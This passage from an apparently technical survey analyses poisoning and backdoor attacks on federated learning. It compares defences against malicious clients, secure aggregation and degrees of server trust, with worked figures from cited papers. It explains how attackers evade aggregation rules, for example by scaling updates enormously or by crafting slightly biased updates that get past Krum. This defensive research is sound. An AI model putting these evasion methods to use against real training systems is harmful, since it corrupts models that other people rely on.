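One of the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues has 34,000 clients, of which 50 take part in each round. A malicious fraction of 0.01% comes to about three clients. Each has a 50/34,000 (0.15%) chance of being in a given round, so at least one of the three appears in about 0.4% of rounds. Over the experiment's 500 rounds, we can expect about two rounds with a malicious client, and there is an 11% chance that none ever appears.

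Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of cross-device training to this effect, but the effect depends heavily on the number of clients per round. Their experiments used 25 or 50, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems can use up to 5,000. The table shows the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client when the population is very large.

| Malicious share of all clients | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
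|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

With 5,000 clients per round, two rounds out of five include a malicious client even at the lowest fraction. If the server uses a plain average, one such client is enough to ruin the model. Drawing only a few clients per round delays the damage but does not prevent it.

Robust rules are less sensitive to n because their effectiveness depends on the malicious share of the round, and the average share is the same however many clients the server draws. When 1% of all clients were malicious, Shejwalkar and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from changing n, except for model poisoning against the plain average. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of 10 backdoor attacks and 21 defences, recommends a large pool of clients and a low selection rate. A larger pool dilutes an attacker who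 has a fixed number of devices, but not one whose share stays constant as the pool grows, as when malware infects a fixed percentage of all phones.

The average share also conceals variation between rounds. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10. On average one of them is malicious, but the actual number varies:

| Malicious clients in the round | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
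| None | 33% |
| One | 41% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three or more | 6% |

If a server using the trimmed mean set m = 1, the average number of malicious clients per round, it would face more than that in 26% of rounds. Covering 99% of rounds would require m = 3, which allows for 30% malicious clients in a round when only 10% of all clients are malicious. Larger rounds need a proportionally smaller margin. If the server draws 50 clients from a very large population that is also 10% malicious, it needs m = 10, or 20% of the round, for the same coverage. With 5,000 clients per round, about 11% is enough.

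Chen and colleagues argue that attacks should not assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, because clients are selected at random. Their point is sound, but their two calculations need correcting.

In one example, the server draws 10 of 100 clients, and the attacker wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. This requires at least 69 malicious clients, which gives a probability of 99.1%, while 68 gives 98.9%. Chen and colleagues put the minimum at 71, which would be correct only if the server could draw the same client twice. The correction is small and makes the attacker no more believable, since 69% of all clients would still have to be malicious.

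The other correction changes the conclusion. Chen and colleagues consider an attack that lasts five consecutive rounds when the server draws 10% of the clients each time. They calculate the chance as 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and call the attack almost impossible. But that is the chance that one particular client takes part in each of five given rounds, and an attacker with several clients does not need the same one each time. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10, at least one malicious client takes part in 67% of rounds. The chance that this happens in each of five given rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. On average, an attacker would get such a run after about 20 rounds.

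The figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore correct for an attacker with a single client, or for an attack that needs the same client to keep a secret state from one round to the next. If malicious clients cooperate, the figure is off by a factor of more than 10,000 at a malicious fraction that Chen and colleagues consider practical.

### The largest fraction a rule can tolerate

If the server has only the clients' updates to go on, no aggregation rule can guarantee a useful result once half of a round's clients are malicious. Suppose ten clients send 1 and ten send −1. The correct average is 1 if the first ten are honest and −1 if the other ten are. The server receives the same 20 numbers in either case, so it produces the same result, which must be at least 1 away from the correct average in one of the cases. This unavoidable error grows with the distance between the two groups, which the attacker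 chooses, so it has no upper limit. A server with its own trustworthy test data could avoid this problem by checking which group's update improves the model.

Malicious clients can shift the median even when they make up less than half of all clients. Suppose they join the nine honest clients from the earlier example, whose values run from 0.6 to 1.4 around an average of 1.0, and each malicious client sends −91. Each of the first eight lowers the median by 0.05, so it falls to 0.95 with one malicious client, 0.9 with two and 0.6 with eight. With eight or fewer, the attacker cannot push the median outside the range of honest values, but a bias of 0.4 in every round could still do great harm. A ninth makes half of the 18 clients malicious, and the median drops to −45.2, midway between −91 and 0.6.

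The trimmed mean has the same limit. It drops the m largest and m smallest of n values, so none remain to average when 2m equals n.

Krum needs slightly more than a bare majority of honest clients. Blanchard and colleagues proved its guarantee only for n greater than 2m + 2. Krum needs an honest majority because it scores each update only by its distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. If the m malicious clients all send the same update, each copy has m − 1 neighbours at distance zero. When n is 2m + 1 or less, those copies fill all n − m − 2 places, so the update scores zero however extreme it is, and Krum can select it. The proof requires one more client than is needed to stop this attack. With ten clients in a round, its condition allows at most three malicious ones, since four would require n to be greater than ten.

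Setting m as high as the rule allows discards honest updates when there are fewer attackers than expected. With 25 clients and m = 10, the trimmed mean uses only the middle five values in each position. Multi-Krum has a similar trade-off. Shejwalkar and colleagues give its condition as n − c > 2m + 2, where c is the number of updates it averages. With 25 clients, Multi-Krum can average up to 18 updates if m = 2, up to 12 if m = 5 and only two if m = 10.

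The smallest nonzero malicious fraction is 1/N, where N is the number of clients, because an attacker must control at least one. A fraction of 0.1% is therefore possible only with at least 1,000 clients, and 0.01% only with at least 10,000. Among 20 hospitals, the smallest possible attack involves 5% of the clients, so applying the 0.1% ceiling would in effect assume that every hospital is honest. For a small consortium, it is clearer to state the number of malicious members and the largest weight they could have.

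### Accuracy at 0.01% to 1%

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested low malicious fractions on three datasets, with far more clients than the 50 to 100 used in earlier studies of untargeted attacks. For FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, they divided each of 3,400 writers' examples into ten parts to make 34,000 clients, and trained for 500 rounds with 50 clients per round. For CIFAR-10, they divided 50,000 photographs among 1,000 clients and trained for 1,000 rounds with 25 clients per round. For Purchase, which contains shopping records in 100 classes, they divided the records among 5,000 clients and trained for 500 rounds, again with 25 clients per round. In all three datasets, the data differed from client to client.

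In the data-poisoning attacks, malicious clients train on mislabeled examples. In the strongest model-poisoning attack, designed by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker trains the model to make more errors, then scales the update to evade the server's aggregation rule. A plain average has no defense against large updates, so the attacker multiplies the update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰.

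The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for the plain average:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST row conflicts with the paper's analysis section. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning lowers it by 10. In the analysis, where accuracy starts at 82.3%, data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, which reverses the order of harm. The version that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy contains the same contradiction. The paper also plots these losses against the malicious fraction, and anyone citing a FEMNIST figure should check that graph first. Until someone resolves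 the conflict, neither pair of numbers is a safe basis for a threat model.

Another problem is that the 0.01% in the model-poisoning column cannot correspond to a fixed, whole number of malicious clients for CIFAR-10 or Purchase. It is a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client for Purchase, which has 5,000. One malicious client would be 0.1% of the clients for CIFAR-10 and 0.02% for Purchase.

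Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from these results that even the plain average is highly robust at practical malicious fractions. They say this contradicts earlier work, which held that one malicious client can stop the average from converging. Their conclusion depends on how they measured accuracy, which was to compare the model's highest accuracy in any round of training without an attack with its highest in any round of training under attack. If an attacker destroys the model in round 300, its best accuracy from the first 299 rounds still counts.

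This matters because, according to the paper, model poisoning prevents any further learning once the server averages in a single malicious client's update. In the FEMNIST experiment, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the three malicious clients is selected during the 500 rounds, and the first selection happens after about 227 rounds on average. The modest drops in accuracy in the table may therefore reflect how much the model had learned before the attack reached it. A server could achieve these accuracies if it saved earlier versions of the model and had reliable test data for choosing the best one, but if it just released the final model, that model might be useless.

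The data-poisoning results are less open to this objection, and the experiments behind them favoured the attacker. Each malicious client trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples for FEMNIST and Purchase and on 50,000 for CIFAR-10, where an honest client had only about 50 examples, a thousandth as many. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited malicious clients to 100 times the average number of examples, the attack did negligible damage to plain averaging, even with 10% of all clients malicious.

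Their evidence for robust rules is stronger. They tested norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. On all three datasets, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data or 0.01% poisoned their updates. In most settings, accuracy fell by less than one point even with 1% of clients malicious. Norm-bounding protected the model as well as the other two rules at these levels. It also needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates and so takes time that grows with the square of the number of updates.

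Shejwalkar and colleagues extended training to 5,000 rounds to see whether small effects could add up. They set the malicious fraction at 0.1% of all clients and used the strongest model-poisoning attack against each aggregation rule. The attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and the model's accuracy kept rising. With norm-bounding, accuracy fell by less than five points.

That is reassuring for a system with so few malicious clients, but at 0.1% the three set-ups would include a malicious client in only 2.5% to 4.9% of rounds, or roughly 125 to 245 of the 5,000. The run also predates PoisonedFL, which Xie and colleagues tested with one sixth of all clients malicious, so neither experiment measured PoisonedFL's effect at 0.1%.

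### Accuracy at 10% and 20%

The same rules perform much worse at the fractions that earlier papers assumed. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks did more harm under the trimmed mean than under norm-bounding when 10% of FEMNIST clients were malicious, even though only the trimmed mean has a theoretical guarantee at that fraction.

Shejwalkar's dissertation includes a separate experiment with 10% and 20% malicious clients, using 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for FEMNIST. The server drew 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds. It had the exact percentage of malicious clients in every round, an assumption that favours the defences. The table gives the final accuracy under model-poisoning attacks, averaged over clients.

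| Dataset and rule | No malicious clients | 10% of all clients | 20% of all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 85.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 84.9% | 56.3% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 84.7% | 58.8% | 25.6% |
| FEMNIST, average | 85.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 85.2% | 72.7% | 56.2% |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 85.2% | 80.9% | 23.7% |

These results are not directly comparable with those at 1% and below, because the CIFAR-10 network was different, training lasted longer, and the accuracies come from the end of training rather than the best round. But these differences don't easily explain the size of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy in most tests at 1%, and more than 25 points at 10%.

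The losses also show that a defense can fail even when the number of malicious clients is within its theoretical limit. When 20% of clients are malicious and the server draws 25, a round has five malicious clients on average. Krum's condition allows up to 11, and the number stays within that limit in more than 99% of rounds. Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 nevertheless fell to 25.6%. The proof bounds how far the attacker can move the result in a round, relative to how much honest updates differ. When honest clients' data vary widely, that bound is loose enough to let an attacker ruin the model.

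Damage rises unevenly with the malicious fraction. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum lost 4.3 points at 10% and 61.5 points at 20%. Researchers who tested only one of these fractions would have judged the rule either fairly safe or useless.

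## Deciding how far the server is trusted

Every accuracy in the previous section was measured with a server that applied its rule faithfully. A threat model should state this assumption about whoever runs the server as exactly as it states the number of malicious clients. There are four common cases.

| Server | What an attacker gains there | Results about malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: follows the protocol and misuses nothing | Nothing | Hold |
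| Honest-but-curious: follows the protocol but tries to learn private data | Clients' private data | Hold while the server can still inspect updates |
| Malicious: may do anything | Control of the shared model | No longer limit the damage |
| None: clients check one another | Votes on other clients' updates | Depend on who does the checking |

### What an honest server has to provide

If the server is honest, the attacker can act only through the clients, so the results of the previous sections apply unchanged. But defences differ in what the server must see and what else it needs.

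| Defence | What the server must see | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The sum of the updates | Nothing |
| Norm-bounding | Each update's length, or proof that it is within the bound | A threshold τ |
| Median | All n values in each position | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | All n values in each position | A value for m |
| Krum | The distance between every pair of updates | A value for m |
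| FLTrust | Each update's length and direction | Clean data |

FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) relies on a small dataset that the server trusts. The server trains on this dataset and uses the resulting update as a reference. Each client's update gets a trust score, which is the cosine of its angle to the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the reference's length and takes their average, weighted by trust score.

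Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three clients send (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−91, 0). The cosines are 1, 0.6 and −1, so the scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. The result is (1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)) / 1.6 = (0.85, 0.3), and the third update has no effect. Because the reference does not come from the clients, this method could in principle work even when most of them are malicious.

An operator can collect or buy a small clean dataset without touching the clients' records, so using one need not violate the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. *BackFed* therefore goes too far when it counts the clean dataset among the field's unrealistic assumptions on privacy grounds. Making the dataset resemble the clients' data is harder. If it doesn't, honest updates will point away from the reference and get low scores.

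The benchmark's experiments assume a trustworthy server that sees every update in readable form and can change both the aggregation rule and the way clients train. They also assume a period without attacks before each test, which lasted about 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. The defence ran during this period because a rule such as norm-bounding changes how the model learns. For Multi-Krum, the server also knew how many updates in each round were malicious. A live system might have neither an attack-free period nor this count.

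Even so, many backdoors got through. The table shows how often they worked on CIFAR-10 when 10% of all clients were malicious.

| Rule | Fixed trigger, many rounds | Optimised trigger, many rounds | Fixed trigger, one round of boosted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 75.8% |
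| Norm-bounding | 48.9% | 100% | 0.0% |

The fixed trigger worked more often under the trimmed mean than under the plain average. The optimised trigger defeated all five rules, but poisoning explains only part of its success, because the attacker designs it to exploit features the model has already learned. It worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began.

### A curious server and the sum of 20 updates

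An honest-but-curious server runs the aggregation rule correctly but may try to learn from the updates it receives. This alone doesn't help an attacker poison the model, but it puts the clients' data at risk. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone who can read a client's update may be able to reconstruct sensitive examples from it.

Secure aggregation removes this risk by letting the server learn only the sum. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients have the values 1.0 and 0.8 and agree on 57.3, the server receives 58.3 and −56.5. Neither number alone reveals a client's value, but they add up to 1.8, the correct sum.

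Suppose 20 clients take part. Nineteen send 1.0 and one sends −91. The server receives only the sum, −72, so the average is −3.6. The sum would be the same if all 20 clients had sent −3.6. The median is 1.0 in the first case and −3.6 in the second, so it can't be calculated from the sum. The server might flag −3.6 as suspicious and discard the round, but it can't identify which client to exclude, and that client can do the same in the next round.

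A curious server therefore weakens defences indirectly, because clients encrypt their updates to protect themselves from it. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust then stop working in their ordinary form. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption makes even norm-bounding harder.

A curious server might also share what it sees with malicious clients. Without secure aggregation, it could give them the honest clients' updates. Knowing these updates made attacks on Krum far more damaging in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's FEMNIST test. With secure aggregation, the server and the malicious clients can subtract the malicious updates from the sum, but this reveals only the total of the honest updates, and only after the round has closed. A threat model should therefore specify whether a curious server may collude with clients.

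### Proving that an update is within bounds

In principle, cryptography can compute a median or Krum on updates that nobody can read. Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive when all clients have to take part. Their system, RoFL, takes the simpler approach of enforcing a limit on each update's length or on its largest value.

Each client shortens its update to fit the limit, then sends the server the masked update along with cryptographic commitments to its values. The client cannot change the committed values afterwards, and the server cannot read them. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the committed values are within the limit without revealing them. The commitments add up just as the updates do, so the server can check that the total it receives matches the values covered by the proofs. In the example with 20 clients, a limit of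 τ = 2 prevents the malicious client from sending −91. The lowest value it can send is −2, which makes the average 0.85.

This stops attacks that depend on a huge update. Lycklama and colleagues tested a single malicious client among 30 on handwritten digits and among 40 on CIFAR-10. Without a limit, the client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 on digits or by 100 on CIFAR-10. Limiting the update's length to 4.0 on digits and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 prevented this. A client that attacked in every round could also keep its backdoor working more than 95% of the time on digits and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. Limits of 1.0 and 5.0 stopped this attack too, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

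Those backdoors affected common inputs, such as any handwritten 7. The limits did much less against backdoors for rare inputs, such as a 7 written with a European crossbar. Few honest clients have examples of a rare input, so their updates do little to correct what the attacker has taught the model. *BackFed* similarly reports that on FEMNIST, a backdoor based on unusual inputs worked 93.8% of the time under norm-bounding and 91.6% under the plain average.

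The proofs add work for the clients and extra exchanges of messages with the server. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) has a table comparing such protocols, including Eiffel (Chowdhury et al., 2022) and ACORN-robust (Bell et al., 2023). The table shows how each client's computation grows with d, the number of values in an update, and n, the number of clients in the round. It leaves out constant factors, so it does not give running times.

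| Protocol | Computation per client | Message rounds per sum | If a client breaks the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | d × n² | 4 | The server still gets a valid sum |
| RoFL | d × log n | 6 | The server has to abort |
| ACORN-robust | d × log n + log² n | 6 + log n | The server still gets a valid sum |
| Armadillo | d + size of a helper group | 3 | The server still gets a valid sum |

Under Eiffel, doubling the number of clients quadruples the work for each of them. RoFL avoids that, but it has to abort the round when a client breaks the protocol. This is a serious weakness against an attacker who only wants to disrupt training, because a client that cannot get a harmful update past the check can still stop the round.

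Armadillo avoids both problems by encrypting the updates so that the server can add them up without reading them. The clients' keys can be added in the same way, and they are much shorter than the updates. A small group of clients helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. These clients do more work than the table shows, in proportion to n. All clients prove that they carried out their steps correctly and that their updates are within bounds.

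With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages, while Armadillo needs three. The server has to wait for slow clients in every round, so this matters more than the extra computation, about 1.6 times as much per client. Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo computes a sum up to 8.9 times faster.

Armadillo still assumes that the server follows the protocol. The settings that Ma and colleagues tested also allow for at most 5% malicious clients. One malicious client in a group of 20 would reach that limit, so a smaller consortium would need different settings. Under any of these protocols, a malicious client can still send any update within the bounds, so none of them can protect better than ordinary norm-bounding.

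### Checking hidden updates with two servers

Rules such as Krum become more practical if two servers share the work. Each client splits every value into two random-looking parts, for example 1.0 into 37.4 and −36.4, and sends one part to each server. Neither server can read the update alone, but together they can calculate with it. *SLVR* (2025) describes a general form of this approach, in which a committee of several servers, or of clients, validates the hidden updates and reveals only the combined result.

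Addition is fast because each server adds up its own parts. Multiplication is slower because the servers have to exchange messages, and comparing two hidden numbers is slower still. The median takes less computation than Krum on readable updates, but it is slower on hidden ones because it needs comparisons in every position, while Krum relies mostly on multiplication. Designers of these protocols have therefore concentrated on Krum and similar rules.

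The number of multiplications is still enormous. With 32 clients there are 496 pairs of updates. For a model with 11 million parameters, measuring the distance between every pair takes about 5.5 billion multiplications. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, reduce this by compressing the updates before comparing them. Their system, ABBR, works in four steps:

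1. Both servers generate the same random table of +1s and −1s. It contains no private data, so they can use it openly.
2. Each server uses the table to combine its parts of an update into a much shorter list, by addition and subtraction alone. With 32 clients, the list has 2,332 values. The distances between these short lists are roughly proportional to the distances between the full updates.
3. The servers compare the short lists and decide which updates to reject. This takes about 1.2 million multiplications instead of 5.5 billion.
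4. They average the accepted updates at full length. Compression may have let a malicious update through, so they first shorten any update that is longer than the median length.

The savings in resources are large. The table lists the resources used in one training round, including setup, with 32 clients and 11 million parameters under FLAME, a defence that filters updates by the angles between them.

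| | Without compression | With ABBR |
|---|---|---|
| Server time | 14,840 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Data exchanged between servers | About 17,200 GB | 3.7 GB |

Over 500 rounds, the server time would fall from 86 days to about 18 hours. Zhang and colleagues also report that ABBR resists attacks almost as well as the uncompressed versions.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, do something similar for FLTrust. Each client adds a random mask r to its update u and sends u + r to one server. The other server knows r and holds the clean dataset. To find the update's length, the servers use the identity

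‖u‖² = ‖u + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(u + r)·r

The server that received u + r can calculate the first term, and the server that knows r can calculate the second. For the third, the server that knows r encrypts r and sends it to the other server, which multiplies it by u + r without decrypting it and returns the result. If u is a single value of 1 and r is 5, the three terms are 36, 25 and −60, which add up to 1.

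The servers find the update's direction in a similar way. The server with the clean dataset then calculates the FLTrust weights. The other server computes the weighted average and removes the masks only from the total. Compression cuts computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a factor of 17. Qin and colleagues report that the defence works when up to 40% of clients are malicious. It is slightly less private than secure aggregation, because the server with the clean dataset learns each update's length and its angle to the reference.

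Both systems assume that the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude. If the servers pooled what they held, they could read every update. Lycklama and colleagues think this assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. Ma and colleagues point out that a company running both servers has to isolate them from each other, which is rarely realistic, while an outside operator adds engineering work and operational risk. Zhang and colleagues still prefer two servers, because the alternative makes clients do the heavy computation with limited resources. Where the clients are institutions, two of them could run one server each, and whoever writes the threat model should then name them and explain why they would not collude.

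### A malicious server

A malicious server can poison the model without any malicious clients, because it can ignore every update and send out any model. A low malicious fraction or a robust aggregation rule does not limit the damage in this case. Clients can test the model they receive on their own data, which would reveal a collapse in accuracy but probably not a backdoor.

The cryptographic protocols do not solve this problem. Armadillo guarantees a valid sum only if the server follows the protocol. In the system by Qin and colleagues, the server holds the clean dataset and sets the weights, so a malicious server could give all the weight to a colluding client. RoFL and ACORN claim to keep clients' data private from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues object that nobody has proved this for the versions that check updates. They argue that a standard technique for proving such protocols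 secure fails once clients also have to prove that they computed their messages correctly.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an insider who could reach a double-digit percentage of phones. This insider fits poorly into the usual threat model, which assumes an honest server, because they could probably control the server too and would then have little reason to use malicious clients. A threat model that combines a double-digit percentage of malicious phones with an honest server therefore needs to explain how the attacker gained control of the phones but not the server.

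An attacker could control many clients without controlling the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that an attacker might compromise a software component used in a popular app, which could give access to many phones. A company might also separate the staff who release the app from those who run the server. This explanation is unnecessary for institutions, which already control their own clients.

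In split learning, as in SplitFed, the clients hold the first layers of the model, so the server has less control over it. The server receives the output of a client's layers and can change those layers only through the gradients it sends back. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tested whether a malicious server could use these gradients to plant a backdoor when all the clients were honest.

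In one attack, the server secretly trained a fake client on images with a trigger and mixed its errors with those of the real clients, giving the fake client's errors up to 96% of the weight. In the other, the server trained a separate network to convert the output of a client's layers into what a backdoored client would have sent. The attacker's advantages included a dataset as large as a client's and from the same source, and knowledge of the design of the clients' layers.

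The results were mostly weak. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the fake client's attack worked well on two of the three networks when clients held only one or two layers. Success rates exceeded 90% on LeNet, one of these two, but the attack failed completely when clients held three layers. On the third network, ResNet9, the success rate was usually close to zero. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the best result was 78.6%, with a single client holding one layer. On CIFAR-10, the attack rarely worked with more than one client. A likely reason is that the fake client's layers started from different random values, so the trigger produced different outputs in the real clients' layers.

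Tajalli and colleagues conclude that split learning is highly robust to such attacks. Their conclusion applies to backdoors, but a malicious server can still ruin the model by overwriting its own layers with random numbers. The result also does not extend to SplitFed, the variant Khan and colleagues studied, if the attacker also controls the server that averages the clients' layers, because that server can rewrite those layers directly.

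Hardware could reduce the need to trust the operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner reading its data or changing its code. It can also prove to clients which program it is running. The server's program could read the clients' updates and take their median inside this environment, while the operator saw only the result. The operator could still block some clients' messages, and everyone would have to trust the chip's design and manufacturer.

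### Training without a server

Without a central server, the clients have to decide among themselves which updates to accept. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, propose a way to do this that lets others check the decisions. A round proceeds as follows:

1. Each client trains and publishes a digital fingerprint of its update, along with the length of each part of the update. The test network has 1.66 million parameters in four parts, so each client publishes four lengths. Nobody reveals an update until all the fingerprints are in, so an attacker cannot tailor its update to the honest ones from the same round.
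2. A public formula assigns each update to between four and six other clients, which receive it in full.
3. These validators compare the update with the median of the updates they hold. They reject it if at least two of the four lengths are more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it, or if the update points clearly against the median direction.
4. The validators publish their votes and the figures behind them. Anyone can recheck the lengths. A client whose update was rejected can demand the data behind the direction test.
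5. Clients that provably cheated are expelled for good. Those whose updates were merely unusual may face a suspension, which lasts five rounds at first and doubles each time.

Abed and colleagues simulated 20 clients learning to classify images of colon tissue, with data that differed between clients. Four of the 20 were malicious. When these four reversed the sign of every value in their updates, PoCQ kept accuracy at 77.2%, while accuracy with the plain average fell to 67.9%. PoCQ rejected almost none of the updates from three attacks designed to stay within the honest range, but these did little harm at this malicious fraction, and accuracy with the plain average stayed above 75% under all three. The protocol added about 8% to the time for each round.

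Like the median, PoCQ works only while fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Under the sign-reversing attack, its accuracy was 77.6% with eight malicious clients out of 20, but fell to 13.2% with ten. Small groups of validators add a further risk. If eight of the 20 clients are malicious and an honest client gets five validators at random, most of them will be malicious about a third of the time. PoCQ counters this by giving less weight to the votes of clients with a poor record.

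PoCQ is good at exposing false votes in the published results. When nine of the 20 clients voted against every update they checked, PoCQ expelled all nine and no honest clients. But expelling clients also shrinks the group. In a test with six false voters and four clients sending carefully disguised updates, PoCQ removed the six voters and suspended four honest clients. Four of the remaining ten clients were malicious, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

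Privacy is still a problem without a server, because each update goes in full to at least four other clients. The selection changes every round, so over 50 rounds practically every client would see updates from every other. A group worried about one curious server would have 19 potentially curious peers instead. Someone also has to combine the accepted updates. Abed and colleagues describe a leader chosen by lottery in each round, but don't explain how the leader obtains all the updates or how the others verify the result.

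### What software platforms offer

Few of these defences are available in the software used to build federated systems. Chen and colleagues listed the features of 14 platforms in 2026. The table groups the platforms by whether their listed features include a robust rule and by how they can hide individual updates from the server.

| Ways to hide updates | No robust rule listed | Robust rule listed |
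|---|---|---|
| None | TensorFlow Federated, FLUTE, FedLab, PFLlib | None |
| Encrypted or multi-party computation, but not secure aggregation | PySyft, FedLearner | FedScope |
| Secure aggregation | FATE, MindSpore, PaddleFL, FedScale, FedML | IBM FL, Flower |

Only three of the 14 list a robust rule, and all three offer Krum. Only Huawei's MindSpore lists a trusted execution environment. A feature in a library may go unused, so the table does not show how many working systems have these protections.

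Chen and colleagues use the table to criticise attacks that rely on greatly enlarged updates. Papers on such attacks often assume that secure aggregation prevents the server from noticing them, but five of the nine industrial platforms do not offer it. However, three of those five list other cryptographic methods that can also hide individual updates. The table lists the other two, from Google and Microsoft, as simulators rather than software for live systems. The assumption is therefore more plausible than the count suggests.

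IBM FL and Flower list both secure aggregation and Krum, but ordinary Krum needs the individual updates, and secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. Unless a platform has a special protocol for combining the two methods, whoever sets up the system has to choose between hiding individual updates from the server and letting the server inspect them.

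## Why the number of values in an update matters

The median and the trimmed mean treat each of the d positions in an update separately. An attacker who can shift the result slightly in one position can usually do the same in all the others, and the small shifts add up to a large one.

### How small shifts add up

Let σ be the standard deviation of the honest values in one position of the update, roughly their typical distance from their average. Suppose the malicious clients, a fraction ε of the clients in the round, all send the same value, σ/√ε away from the honest average. This distance is 2.24σ when ε = 0.2. If the server keeps these values, they shift the mean by ε × σ/√ε = √ε·σ, or 0.45σ in this example.

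A server that knows only roughly how much honest values vary cannot safely discard the malicious values, because a minority of honest clients with unusual data could send the same ones. The malicious values add ε × (σ/√ε)² = σ² to the average squared distance from the honest average, which is no more than the variance of the honest values. Without further assumptions about the data, no rule can guarantee a shift much smaller than √ε·σ. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the median does somewhat better, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.32σ when ε is 0.2.

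Distance in d dimensions is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A shift of √ε·σ in every position therefore produces a bias of

√(d × ε·σ²) = √(εd)·σ

With ε = 0.2 and d = 1,000,000, a bias of √(εd)·σ is about 447σ. A rule whose bound did not depend on d would limit the bias to about √ε·σ, or 0.45σ.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, built an attack that exploits the leeway existing rules left. They also proposed a rule called Bulyan, which combines Krum with the trimmed mean, and proved that it reduces this leeway to the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of values in an update. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) then described an attack that gets past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. An update has so many values that even the best honest one has a few far from the average. An update that is slightly wrong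 everywhere can be closer to the others overall, in which case Krum selects it.

In the same example, a typical honest update lies √d·σ = 1,000σ from the honest average, so the attacker's bias of 447σ is 45% of that distance. It would also be 45% if d were 1,000. However, the differences between honest updates mostly cancel when the server averages them. With 80 honest clients, chance alone typically shifts the average by 1,000σ/√80 = 112σ, in a direction that changes from round to round. The attacker's bias is four times as large and can point in the same direction every round.

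### Effective dimension

The formula √(εd)·σ assumes that honest updates vary equally in every position, which may not be true. A more precise version replaces d with a measure of how the updates actually vary.

The variance of the honest updates in a given direction is the variance of their positions along a straight line in that direction. One direction has the largest variance. The total variance is the average squared distance between the honest updates and their average, which equals the sum of the variances of the d values in an update.

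*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) explains that the guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on the total variance, while those for the best rules depend only on the largest variance in any direction. Ignoring constant factors, the bias can reach √(ε × total variance) for the median and the trimmed mean, and √(ε × largest variance) for the best rules. The ratio of total to largest variance is the effective dimension, r, which lies between 1 and d. It replaces d in the formula, so the bias of a coordinate-wise rule such as the median can reach about √(εr) times the largest standard deviation in any direction.

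The table gives three cases with a million values per update, ε = 0.2 and a largest spread of 1.

| How honest updates vary | Effective dimension | Possible bias of a coordinate-wise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all directions | 1,000,000 | 447 |
| Equally in 1,000 directions and not at all in the others | 1,000 | 14 |
| Variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in each of the others | 2 | 0.6 |

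The bias is small in the last case because honest clients send almost the same value in most positions. An attacker cannot move a median far when most of the values are nearly identical.

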